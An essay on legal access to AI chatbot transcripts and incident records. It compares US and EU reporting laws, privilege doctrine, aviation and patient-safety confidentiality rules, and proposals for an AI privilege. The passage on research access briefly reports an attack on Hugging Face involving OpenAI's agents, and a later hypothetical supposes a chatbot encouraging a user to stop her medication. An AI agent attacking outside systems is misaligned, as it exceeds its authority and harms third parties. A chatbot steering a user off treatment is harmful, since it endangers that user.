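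The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers the rules that define a high-risk system but does not formally cover Article 73, so the article will apply to almost nothing until those rules take effect.

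A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is usually not a high-risk system, but the model behind it comes under separate rules for general-purpose AI. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and report relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can request any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying, which could include transcripts.

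OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that calls for a description of the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs used, and any safeguards that failed. This is closer to a transcript than anything in the American laws, though the provider still writes the description. The code is voluntary, and a provider may show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models |
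|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Providers | Providers |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Serious incident, including a single death | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
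| Must transcripts be kept? | No specific duty | No specific duty | Automatic logs for at least six months | Incident records for five years under the code |
| Can the regulator demand them? | Not under SB 53 | Not yet, but the office can make rules | Yes, for logs | Probably, if needed to check compliance |
| Kept from the public | Incident reports | Incident reports | Confidential information and trade secrets | Confidential information and trade secrets |
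| Privileged material | Silent | Silent in its reporting rules | Silent | Silent |

When a reporting law doesn't mention privilege, the effect differs between Europe and America. In competition investigations by the Commission, EU courts protect a company's communications with independent lawyers who are qualified in Europe and advise on its defense. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's highest court refused to extend this protection to in-house lawyers. If courts apply the same rule under the AI Act, a memo by an AI company's own legal department could be privileged in the United States under *Upjohn* but available to the Commission. National authorities would follow their own country's rules on privilege, which vary.

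### Selective waiver

An American AI company may want to show a regulator its lawyers' report on an incident, to prove that it took the problem seriously or to avoid a penalty. If it does, people suing the company can probably get the report too. Companies have long asked courts to accept "selective waiver", under which privileged material shown to the government stays privileged against everyone else. Nearly every federal appeals court that has considered the idea has rejected it.

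The leading Ninth Circuit case, *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators, said that a former employee had stolen privileged documents from his office and sent them to DC Comics. He asked federal prosecutors to investigate. They subpoenaed the documents from him and promised in a letter not to share them with outsiders except as the law required. He handed them over, and DC Comics then argued that he had waived the privilege.

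The Ninth Circuit agreed with DC Comics. It thought selective waiver would encourage clients to speak frankly to the government, which is not the purpose of attorney-client privilege. The prosecutors' promise made no difference, because a private agreement cannot create a new privilege. The subpoena did not make the disclosure involuntary either, since Toberoff had asked for the investigation and did not claim privilege when the subpoena arrived.

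The main decision accepting selective waiver is *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1977), from the Eighth Circuit, which covers Missouri and neighboring states. The court worried that companies would stop hiring independent lawyers to investigate wrongdoing if showing the results to the Securities and Exchange Commission meant that shareholders could obtain them too. Few judges have followed the decision. Companies kept hiring such lawyers after other courts rejected selective waiver, which weakens the court's prediction. Selective waiver would also let a company share a favorable report with its regulator while hiding it from the people it had injured.

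Companies also usually lose work-product protection for material they give to an agency investigating them, because the agency is usually an adversary. The Second Circuit found in *In re Steinhardt Partners* (1993) that a firm had waived protection by giving a memo to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but said protection might still apply where the agency had agreed to keep the material confidential.

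Privilege restricts access to an AI company's legal analysis much more than to its transcripts, most of which were never privileged. The company could send California the logs and a factual account but withhold its lawyers' memo. If the memo contains the best explanation of the failure, the regulator has to reconstruct that explanation.

In 2006, Congress allowed people to submit privileged information to a federal banking agency, state bank supervisor or foreign banking authority, in the course of its supervisory or regulatory process, without losing the privilege against anyone else (12 U.S.C. 1828(x)). If a bank gives its examiner a lawyer's memo about bad loans, the examiner can use the memo, but a shareholder suing the bank gains no new right to it. The shareholder can still obtain the loan records, because the statute doesn't create new privileges.

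When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it did not add the Bureau to the agencies listed in section 1828(x), and banks worried that giving it privileged documents would waive their privilege. Congress added the Bureau in December 2012. Companies would be similarly reluctant to give privileged documents to an AI regulator that was missing from such a list.

New York may have an accidental advantage because its Department of Financial Services both supervises banks and houses the RAISE Act office. Section 1828(x) protects "any person" who submits information to a state bank supervisor, so an AI company could argue that it covers a legal memo given to the new office. A judge might reply that Congress was writing about the supervision of banks and other financial companies, and a careful lawyer would not rely on the argument until a court had accepted it. A company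 reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services cannot make the argument, because that office is not a bank supervisor.

A state legislature could copy the federal wording into its AI law, but a federal court hearing a federal claim would not have to apply it, because federal privilege law governs there. Protection in every court would require an act of Congress.

### How researchers get transcripts

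None of these laws gives outside researchers a right to incident reports or transcripts. SB 53 lets California share reports with the legislature, the federal government and state agencies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would let more officials compare incidents, but researchers would still depend on companies and users for access.

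Companies sometimes publish transcripts voluntarily, as Anthropic did for one of its cybersecurity incidents. This is quick and lets anyone check the company's interpretation. But the company chooses which transcripts to publish and has little reason to include those that make its safeguards look worst.

Contracts give selected researchers deeper access on the company's conditions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, examine what its agents had done. Mission Local reports that the review covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore describe the agents' behavior in detail but not determine whether OpenAI should have stopped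 it sooner.

California may reduce this dependence. The governor's office says two recently signed laws create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations that verify AI systems. If the legislature also made testing mandatory, as the November report recommends, a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by refusing to sign a contract. The law would still need to specify which records the testers could see.

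Users can donate their chats to researchers. ChatGPT lets users export their history, so a researcher can collect it without OpenAI's help. WildChat, a public dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, contains about a million conversations from people who received free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers record them. Such datasets are useful for studying how models respond to ordinary requests, but less so for measuring rare failures. People who know strangers will read their chats probably confide less, and those who volunteer after a bad experience are not typical users. A de-identified random sample, like the one in the copyright case, avoids both biases, but only the provider can supply one.

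Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the only one of these routes that can compel a company to give researchers data. It lets "vetted researchers" obtain non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and study systemic risks in the EU, which include serious harm to users' mental health. They apply to a national regulator, which decides whether to order access. The company can ask the regulator to amend the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets.

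The article applies to a service only after the Commission has designated it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. A designation limited to search might cover a user's question about train times but not the same user's long conversation about suicide in the same window.

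### Access under a user-held privilege

A privilege that belonged to users would mostly affect demands by regulators. An American agency that subpoenaed a user's chats would have to get the user's permission or find an exception. The privilege would not ordinarily stop a researcher from reading chats that a company chose to share, because privilege applies only in legal proceedings. Lawyers and doctors keep secrets outside court because they also owe a duty of confidentiality. If legislators gave AI providers a similar duty, providers would also need users' consent to release chats voluntarily or share them under research contracts.

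| Route | With a user-held privilege alone | With a duty of confidentiality as well |
|---|---|---|
| Incident summary sent to a regulator | Open if it reports facts without revealing the chat | Open if the law permits the report |
| US regulator's demand for a user's chat | Closed without consent or an exception | Closed without consent or an exception |
| Demand for evaluation transcripts | Open, because no user confided anything | Open |
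| Provider's release of user chats, or a research contract covering them | Open | Closed without consent |
| Donated chats | Open | Open |
| Article 40 request in the EU | Open, because EU law decides | Open, though the provider may face conflicting duties |

Users could still donate their chats if an AI privilege existed, but donating would become riskier. A user who gives a university her chats about depression now has no AI privilege to lose. If she had one, the donation might waive it, and a company she later sued could demand the same conversations from her or from OpenAI. A federal certificate of confidentiality, which many American health studies have, would protect the university's copy from a subpoena, but not her own copy or OpenAI's. A legislature that created an AI privilege could prevent this by adding a clause like section 1828(x), so that giving a chat to an approved researcher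 or a safety regulator would not waive the privilege against anyone else.

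## Aviation and patient safety: records open to investigators but restricted in court

Congress has already passed laws in other fields that let investigators use sensitive safety records but limit what litigants can do with them. One covers cockpit voice recorders, and another covers hospitals' analysis of their own medical errors. The two laws set different limits, and an AI law could borrow from both.

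### Cockpit voice recorders

A cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and background noise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, uses all of it. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, investigators can often work out an engine's speed, or when the landing gear came down, from sound alone.

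After a crash, investigators take the recorder to the Board's laboratory in Washington. A committee listens to the recording and writes a transcript. Its members usually come from the Board, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The passengers' families are not represented on the committee, so the companies they may later sue hear the recording long before the families can.

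Section 1114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code forbids the Board to release any of the audio to the public but requires it to publish the parts of the written transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. The Board must do so at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when it publishes most of its other factual reports. If the pilots discussed a divorce and later a fuel warning, the published transcript would probably include only the discussion of the warning.

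Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) traces the ban to Delta flight 1141, which crashed in 1988 shortly after its crew joked about the flight attendants' dating habits. The release of that audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline. But the statute's notes date the first version to 1982, so the crash may explain the 1990 revision but not the original rule.

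People who sue over a crash can use the published parts of the cockpit transcript, but they can't get the rest of it or the recording through ordinary discovery. Under section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, a judge may let a party have the recording only after listening to it in private. The judge must find that the available transcript does not give the party enough information for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary to fill the gap. A similar test applies to unpublished parts of the transcript, but a party can get those only if the recording is unavailable. The judge must then issue a protective order that confines the material to the lawsuit, and must seal any of it that becomes evidence.

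The same section bars litigants in a suit for damages from using any part of a Board report on the accident. The Board's regulations apply this bar to the report in which it determines the probable cause, not to its investigators' factual reports. A plaintiff can therefore show a jury the investigators' measurements of a cracked engine mount, but needs her own expert to testify that the crack caused the crash.

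According to the federal regulations published in the eCFR, the FAA also does not use the recording to fine anyone or take away a pilot's certificate. This protection is incomplete because the FAA returns the recorder to the airline after an investigation and has no control over what the airline does with it.

Recorders have also lost a lot of evidence. Most kept only the last two hours and recorded over anything older. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to 100 feet, flying over airplanes waiting there. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had taped over the audio of the approach. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which this happened, and at least 14 more since.

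The FAA's rule requires newly built aircraft to keep 25 hours of cockpit audio, at an extra cost of at most about $5,200 per recorder. Of the 114 comments on the proposal, 37 raised privacy. Pilots feared that a longer recording would expose what they had said on earlier, unrelated flights, and some thought crews would start censoring themselves, which could cause accidents. The FAA decided that investigators' needs outweighed these concerns. This was a judgment about values as much as about evidence, because the FAA had no measurements of how pilots talk when they know that more of their conversation will be kept.

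AI providers that delete logs after 30 days keep them far longer than any cockpit recorder keeps its recordings, but an injury involving a chatbot can take months to come to light. In aviation, the airline must also preserve the recorded information for at least 60 days after a serious accident, and longer if the Board or the FAA asks. A similar rule for transcripts would help, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't include one.

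In May 2026, people got around the ban on releasing audio by reconstructing it from images the Board had published. The images were spectrograms, which show the frequencies in a recording. The Board had published them to help identify a ringing noise while investigating the crash of UPS flight 2976 in Louisville, which killed 15 people. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio, used AI coding tools to turn the images back into sound in about ten minutes. He did not publish the result, but other people posted their own reconstructions. The Board temporarily took every investigation's public file offline, and 41 files were still under review at the end of the month.

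An agency that published de-identified excerpts from AI transcripts would run a similar risk, because better software will make it easier to identify the users.

### The Patient Safety Act

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analysis more than recordings. It encourages hospitals and clinicians to report errors to "patient safety organizations", outside bodies listed by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that look for patterns across many hospitals. Reporting is voluntary. In return, the U.S. Code protects what it calls patient safety work product, which comes in three forms:

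- material that a hospital assembles to report to one of these organizations and does report;
- material that the organization itself develops for its safety work;
- records that reveal a hospital's deliberations or analysis within its system for collecting and managing such reports.

The protection is much stronger than ordinary work-product protection, because an opponent in a civil suit cannot overcome it by showing a substantial need. It also keeps the material out of public-records requests and professional disciplinary hearings. A judge can release the material for a criminal case, but only after reading it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Employees can use the material to seek reinstatement if their hospital punished them for reporting an error. The Act also permits disclosure if every hospital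 or clinician identified in the material authorizes it. The patient's consent is not required and is not enough on its own. The material stays privileged after an authorized disclosure.

Hospitals can share the material with approved researchers, within the limits of medical privacy law, and with the Food and Drug Administration. Under the Act, this sharing does not waive the protection, and identifiable material stays protected no matter who receives it. Congress thus gave hospitals a form of selective waiver, which nearly every federal appeals court has refused to give companies.

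The Act does not protect a patient's medical record, billing information or "any other original patient or provider record". Nor does it protect information that exists separately from the reporting system, even if a copy is sent to a patient safety organization. Without this exclusion, a hospital could hide a damaging chart by reporting it. A patient can get a nurse's entry recording that she gave him 10 milligrams of morphine at three o'clock, but if a committee later concludes that two drugs had confusingly similar labels and the ward was short of staff, its analysis can stay private. HHS relied on the same distinction when it wrote the regulations. The Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008) notes that the original records remain available "in most instances" for hospitals to meet their other reporting duties.

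The line is harder to draw for documents that serve several purposes. Tara Loux, a doctor in Florida, sued her former employer BayCare for discrimination after it fired her over surgical errors. She wanted its files on other doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. BayCare stored these "quality files" in a secure database. The files described each incident and recorded what department heads thought of the doctor's care. BayCare sent the most significant cases to a patient safety organization.

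The trial judge ordered BayCare to produce the files because it had also used them for internal purposes such as peer review. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, vacated that order in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc* (Brasher, 2024). The Act does not require a hospital to have created a document solely for reporting. BayCare had also met its duties to the state of Florida with separate documents outside the database. The appeals court told the trial judge to examine the files again under the correct test. He read them privately and ruled that they were privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

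The ruling binds federal trial courts in those three states. It helps safety because the people who run a hospital can read the analysis and act on it without losing the protection. After data breaches, by contrast, lawyers have stopped a company's own engineers from seeing findings, to protect a claim of privilege. The ruling put Loux at a disadvantage, though she could still question the people who fired her, and Brasher noted that the fact of an adverse incident is not privileged. But a manager accused of discrimination has little reason to recall a colleague's errors as fully as the file records them.

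Florida's own courts have been less consistent. The state's constitution gives patients a right to records of "adverse medical incidents". In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not defeat this right by choosing where to put the documents (summarized in Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc*, 2017). Five years later, in *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles*, the Florida First District Court of Appeal let a hospital withhold a safety event report from the parents of an injured child. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, supported the family in a brief, *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc* (2023), and said that state law had required the hospital to create the report. The family settled before the Florida Supreme Court could rule.

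### Why courts have left this to legislatures

Judges once seemed ready to create such protection themselves. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice suit over a patient's death, a federal trial judge in Washington refused to order disclosure of the minutes of staff meetings where doctors had reviewed the care, because he thought doctors would stop criticizing one another if their remarks could be used in court. He required the plaintiff to show exceptional necessity to obtain the minutes. Lawyers for employers and manufacturers then used his reasoning to argue for a general "self-critical analysis" privilege.

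Some trial judges accepted the argument, but it has done badly on appeal. The Ninth Circuit rejected it for routine safety reviews in *Dowling*, the case of the injured seaman. In 2007 the Eleventh Circuit refused to recognize a privilege for medical peer review in a federal civil rights case, although *Bredice* had protected peer review. Brasher recalled in the BayCare opinion that the court had said judge-made privileges "remain disfavored and should not be lightly created". He recognized BayCare's privilege because Congress had written it.

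The Supreme Court gave its main reasons in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), which binds all federal courts on federal privilege law. Rosalie Tung, a business school professor, complained of discrimination after the university denied her tenure. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates such complaints, subpoenaed her tenure file and those of five male colleagues. The university withheld other scholars' confidential letters assessing her work, arguing that reviewers would stop being frank if candidates could read them.

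The Court ruled unanimously against the university. Congress had applied the discrimination laws to universities in 1972 without creating a privilege for peer review, and the justices were unwilling to create one themselves. The letters might also be the best evidence of discrimination, so a privilege would protect universities that had discriminated. The Court thought the harm to candor was speculative, since some reviewers might respond to the risk of disclosure by supporting their criticisms with specific examples. It also saw no obvious way to limit the privilege to universities, because law firms and many other employers depend on confidential reviews too.

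An AI company that asked a court to protect its internal safety reviews would face all these objections. A legislature can answer some of them by attaching conditions that a judge deciding one lawsuit cannot easily impose. For example, the Patient Safety Act protects the committee's opinion but leaves the patient's chart available, and the aviation statute keeps the audio from the public but requires publication of the relevant parts of the transcript.

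### Does protection increase reporting?

The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, where, before 2001, journalists could obtain pilots' reports of safety problems and prosecutors could use them. A law that took effect in August 2001 banned the authorities from disclosing these reports, barred prosecutions based on them, and made it illegal for pilots not to report safety problems.

GAIN Working Group E, an international group that promoted such systems, said that air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The group also gives 15 as the earlier number of reports of losses of separation, which occur when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Those reports rose to between 40 and 50, so the like-for-like increase was about threefold rather than 65-fold. Most of the 980 reports seem to have described kinds of events that controllers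 had not previously reported at all.

Denmark's own figures are consistent with this. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, found that pilots' reports of operational problems had risen by more than 75% in two years. In 2002 the authorities received 3,617 reports of all kinds, about 870 of them on air traffic. Many described situations in which an aircraft could have entered a runway by mistake, and the authorities and air traffic services acted on these.

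These increases are large enough to be convincing, but nobody can say how much of them confidentiality caused. The new duty to report would have raised the numbers by itself. The air traffic service also ran a long briefing campaign, set up a new department to investigate reports, and told controllers what it had learned from those reports. Neither source compares Denmark with a country that changed only one of these things. More reports also do not prove that flying became safer, although unreported hazards are harder to fix.

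Denmark protected individuals who feared prosecution for an honest mistake. American state pollution laws of the 1990s protected companies, and manufacturers in states with these laws were no more likely than others to audit themselves. These are only two cases from different industries, but they suggest that an AI law would achieve more by protecting engineers who report mistakes than by protecting their employers. The Danish protection applied only to controllers who reported within 72 hours, and it did not cover accidents, sabotage, or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol.

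Some hospitals also appear to have used the American statute to hide records from patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS clarifies Patient Safety Quality Improvement Act requirements*, HHS found that some hospitals and clinicians kept patient records only in their protected reporting systems and then refused to disclose them. Others created records to satisfy an outside requirement, destroyed the originals, and claimed that the remaining copies were privileged. HHS said in its 2016 guidance that the Act does not allow either practice.

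This evidence establishes that the abuse happens but not how often, since "some" could mean five hospitals or five hundred. Court disputes do little to show how often it happens, because patients who never learn that a report exists can't sue over it. The Danish figures count the reports that protection produced but leave out anyone who was denied information because of it.

### How the rules would work in an invented AI incident

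In an invented incident, Dana, who has diabetes, sends a health chatbot a photograph of her prescription and asks how much insulin to take. The chatbot misreads 4 units as 40, and she spends four days in the hospital. Earlier in the conversation, she had told it about her drinking and her divorce. Suppose Congress has created an AI safety board with powers like the NTSB's and has combined the aviation and medical rules.

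| Record | Safety board | Dana, if she sues | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her conversation and the photograph | The parts that bear on the error | All of it | A description of the error, without identifying details |
| The model's version, hidden instructions and written reasoning | All of it | Whatever bears on the error, under a protective order | A summary |
| Other users' conversations with the same error | The relevant parts | De-identified extracts, if a judge finds that she needs them for a fair trial | The number of cases |
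| The engineers' candid analysis, written for the board | All of it | No, but she can question the engineers about the facts | The lessons, without the engineers' names |
| The board's report on the cause | The board writes it | She can read it but not use it as evidence | All of it |

The first row follows the medical rule, which lets a patient get her own chart. The aviation rule would be bad for Dana, who would have to convince a judge that she needed her own conversation for a fair trial. The fourth row protects an engineer who writes that the team knew the chatbot misread handwriting and released it anyway. Dana could still question the engineer under oath about what the team knew before the release, and could demand any message from that time showing that it knew. The company could not protect such a message by attaching it to the analysis.

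Now suppose that Dana fainted while driving and injured a cyclist. The cyclist needs the exchange about insulin to show what caused the crash, but he has no claim to know about her divorce. The medical rule would help him little, since he is not the patient. The aviation rule would help him more. A judge could read the conversation in private, release the lines about the dose, and forbid him to use them outside the lawsuit. The lines about her drinking are harder to rule on, because drinking might also have contributed to the crash, and the judge would need help from both sides to decide that.

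### Where the comparison fails

Pilots know a cockpit recorder is running while they work, and most of what it captures is about the flight. Even the new recorders hold only about a day of audio. A chatbot account can hold years of someone's medical worries, quarrels and sexual history, written at home by someone who wasn't thinking about investigators. Full access is reasonable for a cockpit recording but would not be for an account, so an AI safety board would need a rule limiting it to the conversations connected with the incident, and perhaps a judge's approval to go further.

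Aviation investigators also have other evidence. A new airliner's flight data recorder tracks at least 88 measurements, such as altitude and airspeed, and investigators usually have the wreckage and the air traffic control tapes as well. Congress could withhold the cockpit audio from most litigants because they can often prove their case without it. Someone injured by a chatbot's answer may have only the transcript. A judge who applied the fair-trial test honestly would have to release the relevant part in nearly every such case, while a strict application would leave the injured person without evidence.

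The Patient Safety Act assumes that an original record exists apart from the analysis. Hospitals have to keep charts whether or not they report an error, but American law imposes no general duty on AI providers to keep transcripts. If a provider could delete the conversation and keep only its protected analysis, the Act's exclusion for original records would be worthless. A legislature that copied the Act would therefore have to require providers to preserve transcripts, and set a penalty for destroying them, before it protected the analysis.

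Both statutes also depend on institutions that AI lacks. The NTSB has its own laboratory and can take possession of a recorder, while California's and New York's reporting offices receive a company's summary and groups such as METR see what a contract allows. The National Algorithms Safety Board, which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed in 2016 and modeled on the NTSB, would supply the missing institution. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods proposed protecting the analysis of cyberattacks in exchange for disclosure of the facts, which is closer to the evidence rules described here but was not written for AI. If the two proposals were combined, the board would have to be created first, because protecting the records before anyone had the power to inspect them would benefit only the companies that hold them.

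## The proposal for an AI privilege

The aviation and patient safety laws let investigators see a record but limit how litigants can use it. Sam Altman's proposal for an AI privilege would mainly protect users, because people now tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor or a lawyer. No American court has recognized such a privilege. A bill to create one passed the Arizona House in February 2026 but died in the state Senate.

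### From Altman's remark to an Arizona bill

Altman raised the idea of an AI privilege in June 2025, after Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats. *AI Conversations Feel Private. Could They Be Privileged?* (Ward, 2025) describes the idea at that point as little more than a suggestion that AI might need its own version of attorney-client or physician-patient privilege. In September, Altman wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that conversations with AI need "the same level of protection" as those with doctors and lawyers, and that OpenAI was advocating for this with policymakers.

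He also listed exceptions. Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and people might review threats to someone's life, plans to harm others, and dangers to society such as a massive cyberattack. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities if harm was imminent.

These exceptions concern what OpenAI may read and report. A legal privilege also needs rules on who may claim it, how a user gives it up and when a judge may override it. Altman's essay doesn't include any such rules, and most of the disputes in the Tumbler Ridge and copyright cases would depend on them.

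The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would make a person's communication with an AI privileged if the person would have had a privilege when seeking the same advice from a human professional. Its main sponsor, the Republican lawyer Alexander Kolodin, argued that people get the best medical and legal advice only if they can disclose all the facts, including what they did wrong. He wanted the courts to develop the details because he thought a part-time legislature could not keep up with AI, according to Sievers (2026), in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace*.

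He would have left a lot for the courts to work out. A judge applying the bill would have to imagine that the user had consulted a human, with no guidance on the kind of consultation. A talk with a lawyer in a private office is privileged, but it probably isn't if the office's owner records everything and may share it with others. Rakoff thought Claude's privacy policy made talking to Claude more like talking in the recorded office.

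The exceptions to the human privileges would probably carry over to an AI privilege. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) notes that Arizona's privilege for behavioral health professionals does not apply when a client's condition indicates a clear and imminent danger to the client or others. A judge could reasonably read the same limit into the AI privilege.

The House passed the bill 53 to 4, and its sponsors included a Democrat. The Senate's judiciary committee held it on March 11 without a vote, and BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation-tracking service, lists it as dead on June 14.

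Bar associations have mostly argued about existing law. The New York City Bar Association called broader privilege protections "doctrinally sound" in June 2026, but it reasoned that chatbots are tools, so a client who types privileged information into one keeps the privilege. That would help someone in Heppner's position more than a teenager who confides in ChatGPT and has no lawyer or therapist. The New York State Bar Association's *Attorney Professionalism Forum* warns lawyers that the AI company can still "hear" chats that customers pay to keep from other users.

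### Rule 501 and *Jaffee v. Redmond*

A new privilege can come from Congress, a state legislature or the courts. In the early 1970s, the proposed Federal Rules of Evidence included a fixed list of privileges. Congress rejected the list and adopted Rule 501, which leaves federal privilege law to judges but applies state privileges to state-law claims.

This limits the reach of any state privilege. If Arizona had enacted its bill, the privilege would have applied to a wrongful-death suit under Arizona law, even in federal court. It would not have applied to a federal fraud prosecution like Heppner's or to a copyright suit, even if the trial were held in Phoenix.

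The Supreme Court last created a major privilege under Rule 501 in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). The decision binds all federal courts on federal privilege law. Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen and then had about 50 counseling sessions with a licensed clinical social worker. Allen's family sued her and asked for the notes of the sessions. Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over, and the trial judge told the jurors they could assume the notes would have hurt her case. The jury awarded the family $545,000.

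The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the notes were privileged. It reasoned that psychotherapy depends on trust, that all 50 states already had some form of the privilege, and that refusing to recognize it would yield little evidence because patients who feared disclosure would not tell their therapists anything damaging. The Court extended the privilege to social workers partly because many of their clients cannot afford a psychiatrist.

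Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. He thought losing a mother's advice might harm people's mental health more than losing access to a therapist, yet no federal privilege covers conversations with one's mother. His argument also applies to chatbots, since it suggests that a conversation's value and intimacy have never been enough to make it privileged.

Supporters of an AI privilege can't point to anything like the agreement among the states that the Court relied on in *Jaffee*. Ward mentions a 2007 proposal for a qualified privilege covering search-engine queries, but no court has adopted it, and apparently no one has asked one to.

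### Wigmore's four conditions

Federal judges considering a new privilege often require it to meet four conditions from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. Suppose Nora, who can't afford a therapist, talks to a general-purpose chatbot most nights about her panic attacks and her drinking. Two years later, her former husband demands the transcripts in a custody dispute.

Wigmore's first condition is that the communication was made in confidence that it would not be disclosed. Nora probably believes that her chats are private, but her provider may have told her otherwise. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a privacy suit because the plaintiff had agreed to terms under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). If a judge accepted that argument, Nora would have trouble meeting the first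 condition under the same terms. She would be in a better position if she used a product that doesn't keep her chats or train on them.

Confidentiality must also be essential to the relationship. Nora has talked to the chatbot for two years without a privilege, which suggests that she did not need one to start talking to it. She may still have left things out. Evidence on whether users in general do so is limited.

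The third condition is that the community wants to foster the relationship. Public policy is divided on this. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Even in Arizona, the committee that approved the privilege bill also approved a bill the same day to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors. Legislators who worry that people rely too much on chatbots are unlikely to want the law to encourage that reliance.

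Finally, the harm that disclosure would do to the relationship must outweigh its benefit to the lawsuit. Nora's case meets this condition fairly well, because her former husband can question her, call witnesses and seek an expert assessment. But if she sued the provider because the chatbot had encouraged her to stop taking her medication, the transcript might be the only good evidence. A judge creating a privilege for all cases has to consider both kinds of lawsuit.

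Nora would probably lose on the second and third conditions today. Ward also expects courts to leave the matter to legislatures, partly because it is unclear whether the other party to the relationship is the company, the chatbot, or a particular version of the model that the company will soon replace.

### Would a privilege make users more candid?

Most of the argument for a privilege depends on the assumption that people speak more freely when they know a court can't obtain what they say. The best-known test of this assumption is a survey of patients and therapists in Texas, published in 1982 by Daniel Shuman, a law professor, and Myron Weiner, a psychiatrist. They found that few patients knew whether the law gave them a privilege and that most relied on their therapist's ethics for confidentiality, and concluded that the privilege had little effect on whether people sought treatment.

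Patients already in therapy are a poor guide to people who stayed away out of fear. Still, the result should make legislators cautious, because a rule that people don't know about can't change what they say. It also suggests that chatbot users may be missing the protection of a duty of confidentiality rather than a privilege. The Texas patients trusted a professional who had such a duty, and an AI company has no comparable one.

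In a study published in 2025, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues at Duke University interviewed 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Some participants wrongly believed that the health privacy rules that bind licensed therapists also protected their chats, though 21 interviews are too few to establish how common this mistake is. A privilege would not make people who believe this more candid, because they already think they have that protection.

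Robbins argues in *Against an AI Privilege* that people already disclose sensitive information to services that have no privilege, so the gain from creating one is speculative. OpenAI's figures are evidence of such disclosure. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Newspapers had reported several months earlier that a court had ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats.

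The figures don't include what people chose not to type. There is some evidence that fear of being watched changes behavior online. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. But most users have less reason to think about an opponent in a future lawsuit than about the police after months of news about mass surveillance. Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* described some users as skittish about their chats becoming evidence, but that was a reporter's impression and doesn't show how many held back.

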